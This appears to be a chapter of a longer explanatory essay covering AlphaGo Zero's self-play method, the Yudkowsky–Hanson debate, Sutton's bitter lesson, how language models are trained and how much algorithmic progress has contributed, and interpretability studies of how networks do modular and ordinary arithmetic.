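Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It learned first from human games and then by playing itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the next version, which dropped several of AlphaGo's parts. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and no hand-made descriptions of the board. It had one neural network instead of two, and it no longer played fast, random games from a position to the end to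 help judge it.

It learned in a loop, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe in detail:

1. The network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it returns a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the player to move is certain to win.
2. Before each move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations 1,600 times. It prefers moves that have led to good positions so far, plus moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
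3. The program counts how often the search chose each move, turns the counts into probabilities, and picks its move accordingly.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its values closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next round of games, which makes the search stronger, and so on.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search chooses it 800 times out of 1,600. The network's new target for that move is 50 per cent. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the target for the value is 1. Training reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty for large parameters, where v is the predicted value, z the result, p the network's probabilities and π those of the search. The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than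 the network does alone, so the network can keep improving by training to match the search.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives the Elo ratings from a tournament between the versions. A player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four.

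| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only, no search | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative opponent, because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also had human games and hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The match shows that a program could become the strongest Go player in the world without this human knowledge. It doesn't prove that the knowledge did harm, because the two programs may have differed in other ways, such as length of training. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's view that AIs of this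 kind can "perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network to predict the moves of human experts. The copy predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences, called joseki, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

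Two changes to the design, neither specific to Go, greatly improved play. Replacing the old type of network with a residual network, in which the input to a group of layers is added back to their output, raised the rating by over 600 points. Using one network for both moves and values added about another 600. Yudkowsky expected this sort of gain from architecture. But residual networks came from Microsoft researchers working on image recognition, so the insight had spread from one company to another, as Hanson expected.

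### Where the knowledge went

AlphaGo Zero discarded human expertise in Go, but its short learning program acquired a huge amount of knowledge by playing against itself. After training, the network's parameters held that knowledge, and even the smaller network had more than 20 million of them.

AlphaGo Zero also needed far more experience than any professional does to acquire its knowledge. It played 4.9 million games in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that adds up to about 12 years of thinking, so around 1,500 games must have been going on at once. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

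That was possible because a computer can follow the rules of Go perfectly, play a game in a minute or two, and determine with certainty who won. Nobody can test ways of running a business or raising a child five million times in three days.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) showed that the method worked beyond Go. Its program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules and beat a world-champion program at each. In chess, it replaced decades of hand-written knowledge about things like king safety. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess after about 20 million games, or four hours of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), though the training used thousands of specialised chips.

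The learning program was general, but each network it trained was specialized for one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. DeepMind had to start again with random parameters for every game.

MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, learned its own model of what would follow from each move and used it to look ahead, whereas AlphaZero had used a perfect copy of the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games, for which it had no rules to search with. Its learning program was somewhat more complicated than AlphaZero's, since it had to learn to predict the game as well as play it.

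### One more simple tool

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson's view, accumulated human skill was supposed to stop AI from advancing quickly. DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go theory, and the program had improved. Yudkowsky recalled saying, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought events had borne this out.

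He drew two further lessons. Hanson expected AI to depend on many specialised components from many companies, but one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a system simpler than the one before it. Computers had also gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing them all in about two years, without any AI system improving its own design.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world that suits self-play. But he argued that humans also had everything they needed to master Go, and they took centuries to do it. He said that if Hanson wanted to argue that the real world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly, Hanson should say so openly, so that people could watch for evidence against it.

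Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities. Computers sort lists far better than people can, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, finds patterns that people miss. All these tools together had not come close to human-level AI, because engineers solve most real problems with complex combinations of them, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive new tool of this kind. He had claimed only that simple tools would not be enough, not that nobody would find another one. He argued that the best evidence about broad systems is how complex the existing ones are, and that the human brain is the main example.

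This is a fair defence of what Hanson said, but it has two weaknesses. First, it treats each tool as one more item on a list, regardless of how much the tool can replace. A reader pointed out that earlier Go and chess programs had been complex combinations of the kind Hanson described, and that DeepMind had improved performance by removing the details. Sorting has never replaced most of a larger system in that way. Second, the brain is only one example.

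Hanson has the stronger argument about breadth, at least for AlphaGo Zero. A program that masters one game shows that a task can be much simpler to learn than it looked, but it doesn't show that one method can learn most tasks. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a bigger jump than smooth progress would produce, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He still thought that intelligence consisted of many tools, none of them fully general, and that human-level AI was at least a century away. He suggested that AI could not yet match even insects, which reliably solve many small, messy problems. His estimate of a century or more now looks far too long, given what language models have done since.

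Another reader of Hanson's reply leaned towards his view but named two kinds of evidence that would push him fairly strongly towards Yudkowsky's:

- a confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform after all
- a long record of AI systems that gain ability without gaining complexity

The first has not arrived, since neuroscientists still disagree about whether even the cortex uses one circuit.

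The second has arrived in part. DeepMind's programs became stronger or more general from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero as their designers removed parts. MuZero needed less information from its designers, but its learner was slightly more complicated. Results were mixed in games that more closely resemble the world, such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, two video games in which players can't see the whole map. DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human data to start learning. OpenAI's Dota program began with random play, though its programmers helped it in other ways, such as by writing hand-tuned rewards and scripting some of its purchases. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that both programs needed human data to start, which is wrong about OpenAI's.

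### The bitter lesson

The most expensive ingredient of AlphaGo Zero was computing power, which isn't quite architecture or content. In 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but later progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes them. The lesson is bitter because the winning method uses so little of what the researchers know.

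Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, each of which had once seemed to need expert knowledge of its subject. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could make use of almost unlimited computing, and AlphaGo Zero combined them.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex because the world is, although it is sometimes read as saying that intelligence is simple. It concludes that researchers should stop trying to write those contents down and build only methods that can discover them. This position agrees with the compact-theory view about the learning program and with the many-parts view about the knowledge a mature system holds. It also explains what went wrong with Cyc better than a shortage of assertions does.

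His examples are all successes, and they come from fields with plenty of data or a simulator that takes little computing power to run. He didn't show that every subject will go the same way, or how long any of them will take. General methods also need people to design them. Without better networks, DeepMind's program would have been rated about 1,200 Elo points lower, and DeepMind would have needed more computing power to make up the difference.

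In a 2025 interview, Sutton called language models a dead end and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. Language models use an enormous amount of computing, which fits the lesson, but training them on text that people have written is a way of putting in human knowledge. Developers have already moved partly toward learning from experience, since they now train language models by trial and error after the models have learned from text. The first AlphaGo also learned from people first and then from itself. DeepMind later dropped the human part in Go, but it is much less clear whether anyone can do so for subjects that have no fixed rules and no certain winner.

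### Scoring the debaters

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went back to the debate in 2023 and asked whose incidental predictions had done better. It called five of them fairly clear:

| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky |
| Would hand-designed AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Would AI systems be able to share what they had learned? | Hanson |
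| Would improvements to one AI system carry over to others? | Hanson |
| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | Hanson |

The last result counts most against Yudkowsky's view. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Some undiscovered program might still do this, but anyone who relied on his guess would have been very surprised that, over the next fifteen years, developers kept getting better systems by spending more on computing. Hanson wrote in 2011 that successes come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously.

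The post did not score the two questions that matter most here. The first is how valuable human content is. AlphaGo Zero favoured Yudkowsky, but language models learn from a large part of everything people have written, which favours Hanson. The second is whether simple architectures would be very general. Yudkowsky later said he had argued that they would and that Hanson had been further from the truth, but the post reported finding no clear statement of that argument in the debate. Overall, the post put Hanson slightly ahead.

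Some readers disagreed. One would have credited Yudkowsky on sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse surprisingly little of the old one. That reader would have credited Hanson on human content, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people and game-playing programs have been the exception. Another commented that a prediction was probably too vague to count as one if people still argue long after the event about whether it came true.

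The overall score means little because the predictions were so few and so open to interpretation. One reader more usefully compared the two issue by issue, giving Yudkowsky a clear advantage on the generality of AI architectures and the timing of powerful AI, and Hanson one on the importance of computing power, enormous investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. Hanson wrongly expected many specialised designs, while Yudkowsky underestimated how much else a good design would need.

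## Large language models: a short program and a vast amount learned

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without human games because its programmers gave it the complete rules. Nobody can write down complete rules for conversation, law or cooking, so developers start by training large language models on what people have written about these subjects. These models are the most general AI systems so far, and both sides of the dispute cite them.

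### Guessing the next word

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. It works in tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and most models have a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 250,000 of them. Nearly all language models since 2018 have been transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer works like this:

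1. It replaces each token in the text with a list of numbers, often several thousand long.
2. In a step called attention, each token's list takes in information from earlier tokens. The model scores how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a mixture in those proportions.
3. A small network then transforms each token's list separately.
4. Steps 2 and 3 make up one layer. The model repeats them through dozens of layers, each with its own parameters.
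5. It converts the last token's final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the text is "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too". When the model processes "it", the attention scores might be 2 for "trophy", 0 for "suitcase", and low enough to ignore for the other words. Each weight is e raised to the score, divided by the total, which gives 0.88 for "trophy" and 0.12 for "suitcase". The list for "it" therefore takes in mostly information about the trophy, and "big" becomes a more likely next word than "small".

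The parameters start out as random numbers, so at first the model's predictions are useless. The training program has the model predict each token of a passage from the ones before it. It scores each prediction as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one in a thousand scores about 10. The program then works out which way to nudge each parameter to lower the average score. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Some tokens are hard to predict. A model that can't multiply, for example, will rarely guess what follows "17 × 24 =".

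A model with only this training may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times and get it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above average and the six failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences.

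A language model can use tools without a new kind of network. The model writes a request, such as a calculation or a short program to run. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

### The size of each part

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published nanochat, a small chatbot with code for all these stages. Its basic version costs about $100 to train. Because everything is public, anyone can measure each part.

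| Part of nanochat | Size |
|---|---|
| Code | about 8,300 lines, or 2.7 million bits |
| Random seed | one whole number |
| Parameters | 561 million |
| Parameters stored at 16 bits each | 9 billion bits (1.1 gigabytes) |
| Main training text | 11.2 billion tokens, or about 54 billion characters |

The code relies on software libraries that run to millions of lines, but these mostly provide speed and features that nanochat doesn't use. In February 2026 Karpathy published a 200-line program that trains and runs a tiny transformer without any libraries. It would be far too slow to train a large model, but its method is essentially the same as nanochat's. Nielsen doubted that anyone would find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI. The program for next-word training is well under that limit if the training text isn't counted as part of it.

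nanochat itself is a poor example of intelligence. Karpathy compared talking to it with talking to a kindergartener, and even after reinforcement learning it solved only about 8 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems. But much the same method produces far better models when developers scale it up. Olmo 2 32B came out in March 2025 from the Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen founded three years after warning of the complexity brake. The institute published its code, text and parameters. The model has 32 billion parameters, or about 512 billion bits at 16 bits each, and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The institute reported that it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, on a range of standard tests.

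### Where the information comes from

Because rerunning the training recreates the parameters, their description length can't be much greater than that of the code, the text and the seed together. (In practice, processors may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently, so an exact repeat also requires fixing the order.)

Before training, nanochat's parameters look random, but a few lines of code can regenerate them all from one whole number, the seed, so their description length is tiny. Any large increase in that length during training has to come from the text.

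A model can learn far more information from its training text than its code contains. In 2025 researchers at Meta, Google DeepMind, Cornell University and NVIDIA trained transformers on random strings, which have no shorter description, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, nanochat could hold 2 billion bits from its training text, about 750 times the length of its code. A model trained on ordinary writing needn't fill this capacity, but even a hundredth of it would be several times the length of the code. This is consistent with Legg's theorem, which applies only to what a predictor contains before it sees any data.

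The parameters are also much too small to hold the text. At about one bit per letter, nanochat's 54 billion characters of training text contain six times as many bits as its parameters. For Olmo 2 the ratio is over thirty, even without counting repeated text. Training therefore has to discard most of the text or find shorter ways to represent it, but these ratios don't show how far it finds general methods.

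None of this shows that AGI needs so much text. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Olmo 2's 6 trillion tokens are about 45,000 times as much. Cosmides and Tooby would expect a learner without crib sheets to need far more experience than a child. Language models do need far more, though developers were able to supply it. The text may also contain many of the crib sheets. The people who wrote it had brains that already expected solid objects to stay solid and other people to have motives, and those expectations shape nearly every sentence.

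### One method for many subjects

For the compact-theory view, the most impressive fact about language models is that their method changes little from one subject to another. Researchers once built separate programs to translate, summarise and answer questions. A transformer learns all three by predicting text, and nobody wrote separate modules for grammar or algebra. Computer code and mathematics are already text, and developers can add images by cutting them into small squares and treating each square much like a token.

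In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for forecasts about AI, commented on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had trained a simple, standard transformer with a great deal of computing power, and it had beaten many specialised programs without further training for their tasks. OpenAI had then made the model much better mainly by making it bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead of the rest, as DeepMind had in Go, and a year later he judged that GPT-3's lead had been a year or two.

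This is strong evidence for the compact-theory view's claim that a short learning program can produce a wide range of abilities, which AlphaGo Zero left open. It is little evidence for the view's claim about a few principles, because performance can improve without them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers can train systems directly on the measures they use to judge them, so performance can keep improving without a mature scientific theory.

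### What people still put in

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post predicted in 2017 that any general AI would have to get most of its knowledge from human testimony, and the prediction has held up well. The reader argued that a Go player can get everything needed from the board and the rules, but people learn most of what they know from other people. Someone who has never been to China, for example, can't deduce facts about it from personal experience.

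If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions is equivalent to ten words, together they come to 300 million words. Olmo 2 trained on about 15,000 times as many, which supports Hanson's view that content is important.

Today's developers also filter the text they collect, choose the proportions of different kinds, and add more by paying people to write it or generating it with other models. Then they build tasks for reinforcement learning. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that make practice environments, where models learn skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel sees this as a sign that the learning method is deficient. He argues that if developers were close to a learner as good as a person, they wouldn't need to train it in each skill beforehand, because it could learn on the job, as a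 new employee does.

Practice environments share features with both approaches. People write each one by hand, as Cyc's staff wrote assertions, but an environment contains only a task and a way to check the result, and the model has to discover how to do the task. Students do thousands of exercises at school without needing a separate part of the brain for each one, and a model may likewise not need a separate part for each environment. This comparison holds only if practice at some tasks helps with others. If a model had to practise every job separately, the full list of environments would amount to a many-parts design with one learning algorithm.

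Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the strongest form of this possibility, in which developers need millions of recorded attempts at every job and take years or decades to collect them. It concludes that shortages of data would slow AI progress but not keep it from accelerating. Mathematics offers some evidence that practice on some tasks helps with others. The invariant subspace problem was open until December 2026, so Claude could not have been trained on a practice task that included its answer. But the practice may have carried over only a short distance, from many solved problems in mathematics to an unsolved one. A better test would be whether practice in mathematics helps with running a shop.

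### Two large gains and many small ones

Yudkowsky expected about ten deep insights to be enough, and Hanson expected thousands of small ones. Several research groups have since tried to measure how much each improvement to language models contributed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's average prediction error:

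L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. More parameters or more text shrink the last two terms but not E, because no model can predict text perfectly. The researchers assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages, and estimated the percentages that best fitted the results.

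Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though anything from 5 to 14 months was plausible. Growth in computing contributed more to performance than better methods did. Their formula assumed a steady rate of halving, so the result isn't evidence that inventions arrived steadily. Some versions of the formula in which the benefit of more parameters and text could change over time fitted almost as well.

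If the computing needed to reach a given error halves every eight months, the saving between 2012 and 2023 adds up to 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements to find out where that saving came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with what came before it, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two, and their effects partly overlapped. They also measured the saving from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer. (An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, so details from far back tend to fade.) Multiplying all the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9. Adding published estimates for better text and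 other changes they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

To explain the gap, the researchers compared LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the trend continues to the size of the leading models of 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much. Because savings in computing multiply, they are easiest to compare by counting doublings.

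| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Doublings (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| All other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers with larger budgets to put most of the increase into more parameters. Two years later, DeepMind researchers corrected this advice, finding a better balance in which parameters and text grow in equal proportion. This correction and the transformer account for 88 per cent of the doublings.

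On these figures, Yudkowsky was much closer to right than Hanson, at least about training efficiency. The transformer could count as several insights, since its designers combined attention from translation research with residual connections from image recognition and a few other ideas. Even then, the list is much nearer to ten insights than to thousands.

But the most important number is an extrapolation. Training the LSTMs in the experiment took less than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while training the leading models of 2023 took about 10^22, or 100,000 times as many. Extending the trend that far would turn a small error in it into a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. Their study covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

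The finding also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If developers stopped inventing new methods but kept buying more computers, their transformers would still look more efficient every year compared with LSTMs of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, apparent progress is 63 per cent a year measured against LSTMs and zero against an ordinary transformer.

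Anson Ho has since accepted much of this criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho also reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times lower than the 2024 study found, because the study treated all laboratories alike, though some have better methods than others. Ho's best guess is still that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year once reinforcement learning and similar training count, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about a million in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to see how algorithms alone could explain that, because the two models look fairly similar as programs.

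### Better text or better programs

Much of the missing factor may come from the training text. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in computing doesn't explain. Epoch AI gives several of Millidge's reasons. One is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about.

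Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained a model with every combination of recipe and text collection, and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest budget, the better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and the better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

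If those two savings multiplied, using the newest recipe with the newest text would save a factor of about 44. The combined gain that Patel and Han measured, 57 per cent a year, amounts to a factor of only about 15 over six years. So the two kinds of improvement partly replace each other, although the researchers describe them as mostly independent.

The results also depend on the test. Training on one collection, the Pile, gave worse scores than training on the text from 2019, probably because the Pile included patents, legal opinions and computer code, which are little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the order.

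The larger gain from text came mostly from general methods, so it is weak evidence for the many-parts view. The collection from 2019 contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The one from 2025 began with a scrape of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. That filter is another short learning program. Text that people write to teach one particular skill is better evidence for the many-parts view, but Patel and Han did not test it.

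### What the efficiency figures leave out

Hanson's thousands of small insights may be real and still barely appear in these studies, because a change that saves no computing can be essential if training fails without it. As developers make models larger, processors run out of memory, and the adjustments to the parameters can grow until they ruin the model. Patel and Han think better recipes have mainly helped by making large amounts of computing usable. They compare early models to sailboats and recent ones to container ships, which aren't necessarily faster but can carry far more cargo. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found changes that hardly improved efficiency but made training more reliable.

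Sam Altman told Lex Fridman in an interview that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 came from a great many small improvements, while outsiders often describe GPT-4 as the same idea with much more computing. Both accounts may be right, because a company might need hundreds of fixes to use that much computing, and later teams might then drop many of them. The first system to reach a new level of ability tends to be more complicated than it has to be, so the length of a leading company's code is only an upper bound on how much code those abilities require.

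Prices suggest that the bound falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of postgraduate science fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Estimates differ widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Cheaper hardware and price competition explain part of the fall. Another part comes from training small models on the output of large ones, so a cheap model may depend on an expensive one having been built first.

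Companies' explanations for their progress also mix a few large causes with much routine work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing and organisational investment, and found no significant speed-up from AI in its own research. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the phrase here means only that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Both statements could be accurate if AI's help saves effort but has not yet changed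 the trend.

The effect seems to be larger at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an outside assessment by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions properly.

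If AI assistants can speed up progress by writing code and running experiments, then progress must depend partly on a large amount of such work, as Hanson expected. But this work could include the search for a new architecture as important as the transformer. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, expects new ideas to matter more again. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research starting in 2026.

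A much better algorithm might not improve AI right away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that better algorithms have mostly helped at large scale, and considers an extreme case in which they help only as long as there is enough computing to use them. Suppose that, in matching units, the quality of algorithms is 10 and the available computing is 20. An invention that raised quality to 20 would double what AI can do, but one that raised it to 1,000 would do no more than that until someone built more computers. Small experiments might not show that the second invention was better. Salamon and colleagues expected a simple theory to bring AGI with little warning, but if this extreme case is close to the truth, the largest jumps would require new data centres, which are hard to build unnoticed.

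## What trained models contain: general methods or many separate rules

A short learning program could still produce a model that relies on thousands of unrelated tricks. It is hard to tell from the model's answers alone, because memorised answers can look the same as worked-out ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to work out how the learned numbers inside a trained network lead to an answer. Many of them study addition, because a model could do it from memory, by rules of thumb or by a general method, and people know roughly what each would look like.

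### Adding on a circle

The clearest result comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

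The network first memorised its training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. By then it had learned this method:

1. Turn each number into an angle by multiplying it by a fixed step. With a step of 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees, 50 becomes 70.1 degrees and 80 becomes 328.1 degrees, after dropping whole turns.
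2. Add the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total is 398.2 degrees, which points the same way as 38.2.
3. Turn every possible answer into an angle in the same way, and score it by the cosine of its distance from the total. The angle for 17 is also 38.2 degrees, so 17 scores 1, the maximum.
4. Do the same with steps of 35, 41, 42 and 52 113ths of a turn, and add up the scores.

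One step would not be enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With the step of 14/113, the wrong answer 25 is 3.2 degrees from the total and scores 0.998. With the step of 35/113, it is nearly opposite the total and scores −0.99. If all five steps count equally, the correct answer, 17, scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4.

Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network, so the researchers needed good evidence that it was there. Of the network's 512 neurons (units that each combine their inputs into one number), 433 closely followed a wave with one of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others cut its prediction error by 70 per cent.

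The general method had developed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The learning program included a penalty for large parameters, a preference for simplicity that takes one line of code. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table, so training eventually removed the table. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never generalised from so few examples.

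Other small networks solve the same problem differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that networks much like Nanda's often learn a method called Pizza, which averages two points on the circle instead of adding two angles. Some networks contained several imperfect copies of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons likewise narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends on how detailed a description of the method one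 uses.

### Rules of thumb in language models

Nanda's network learned only one task, whereas Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied models trained on ordinary text: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. The component mattered if this change made the model less likely to answer 158.

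In the smaller Llama, the components the researchers identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. For example, one responded to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and made those answers more likely. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons for each operation to at least one kind of rule.

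A model can subtract this way without any neuron that subtracts. Suppose one rule makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from about 95 to 66 per cent on average, so the remaining rules could often still produce the answer. Nearly half of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one. This looks a lot like Minsky's picture of many imperfect methods, in which some work where others fail.

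Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a slightly newer Llama and found a single algorithm. In their account, the models represent each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add by rotation, much as Nanda's network does. When they replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the neurons' real activity. They could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and they acknowledge that the models may also use other methods.

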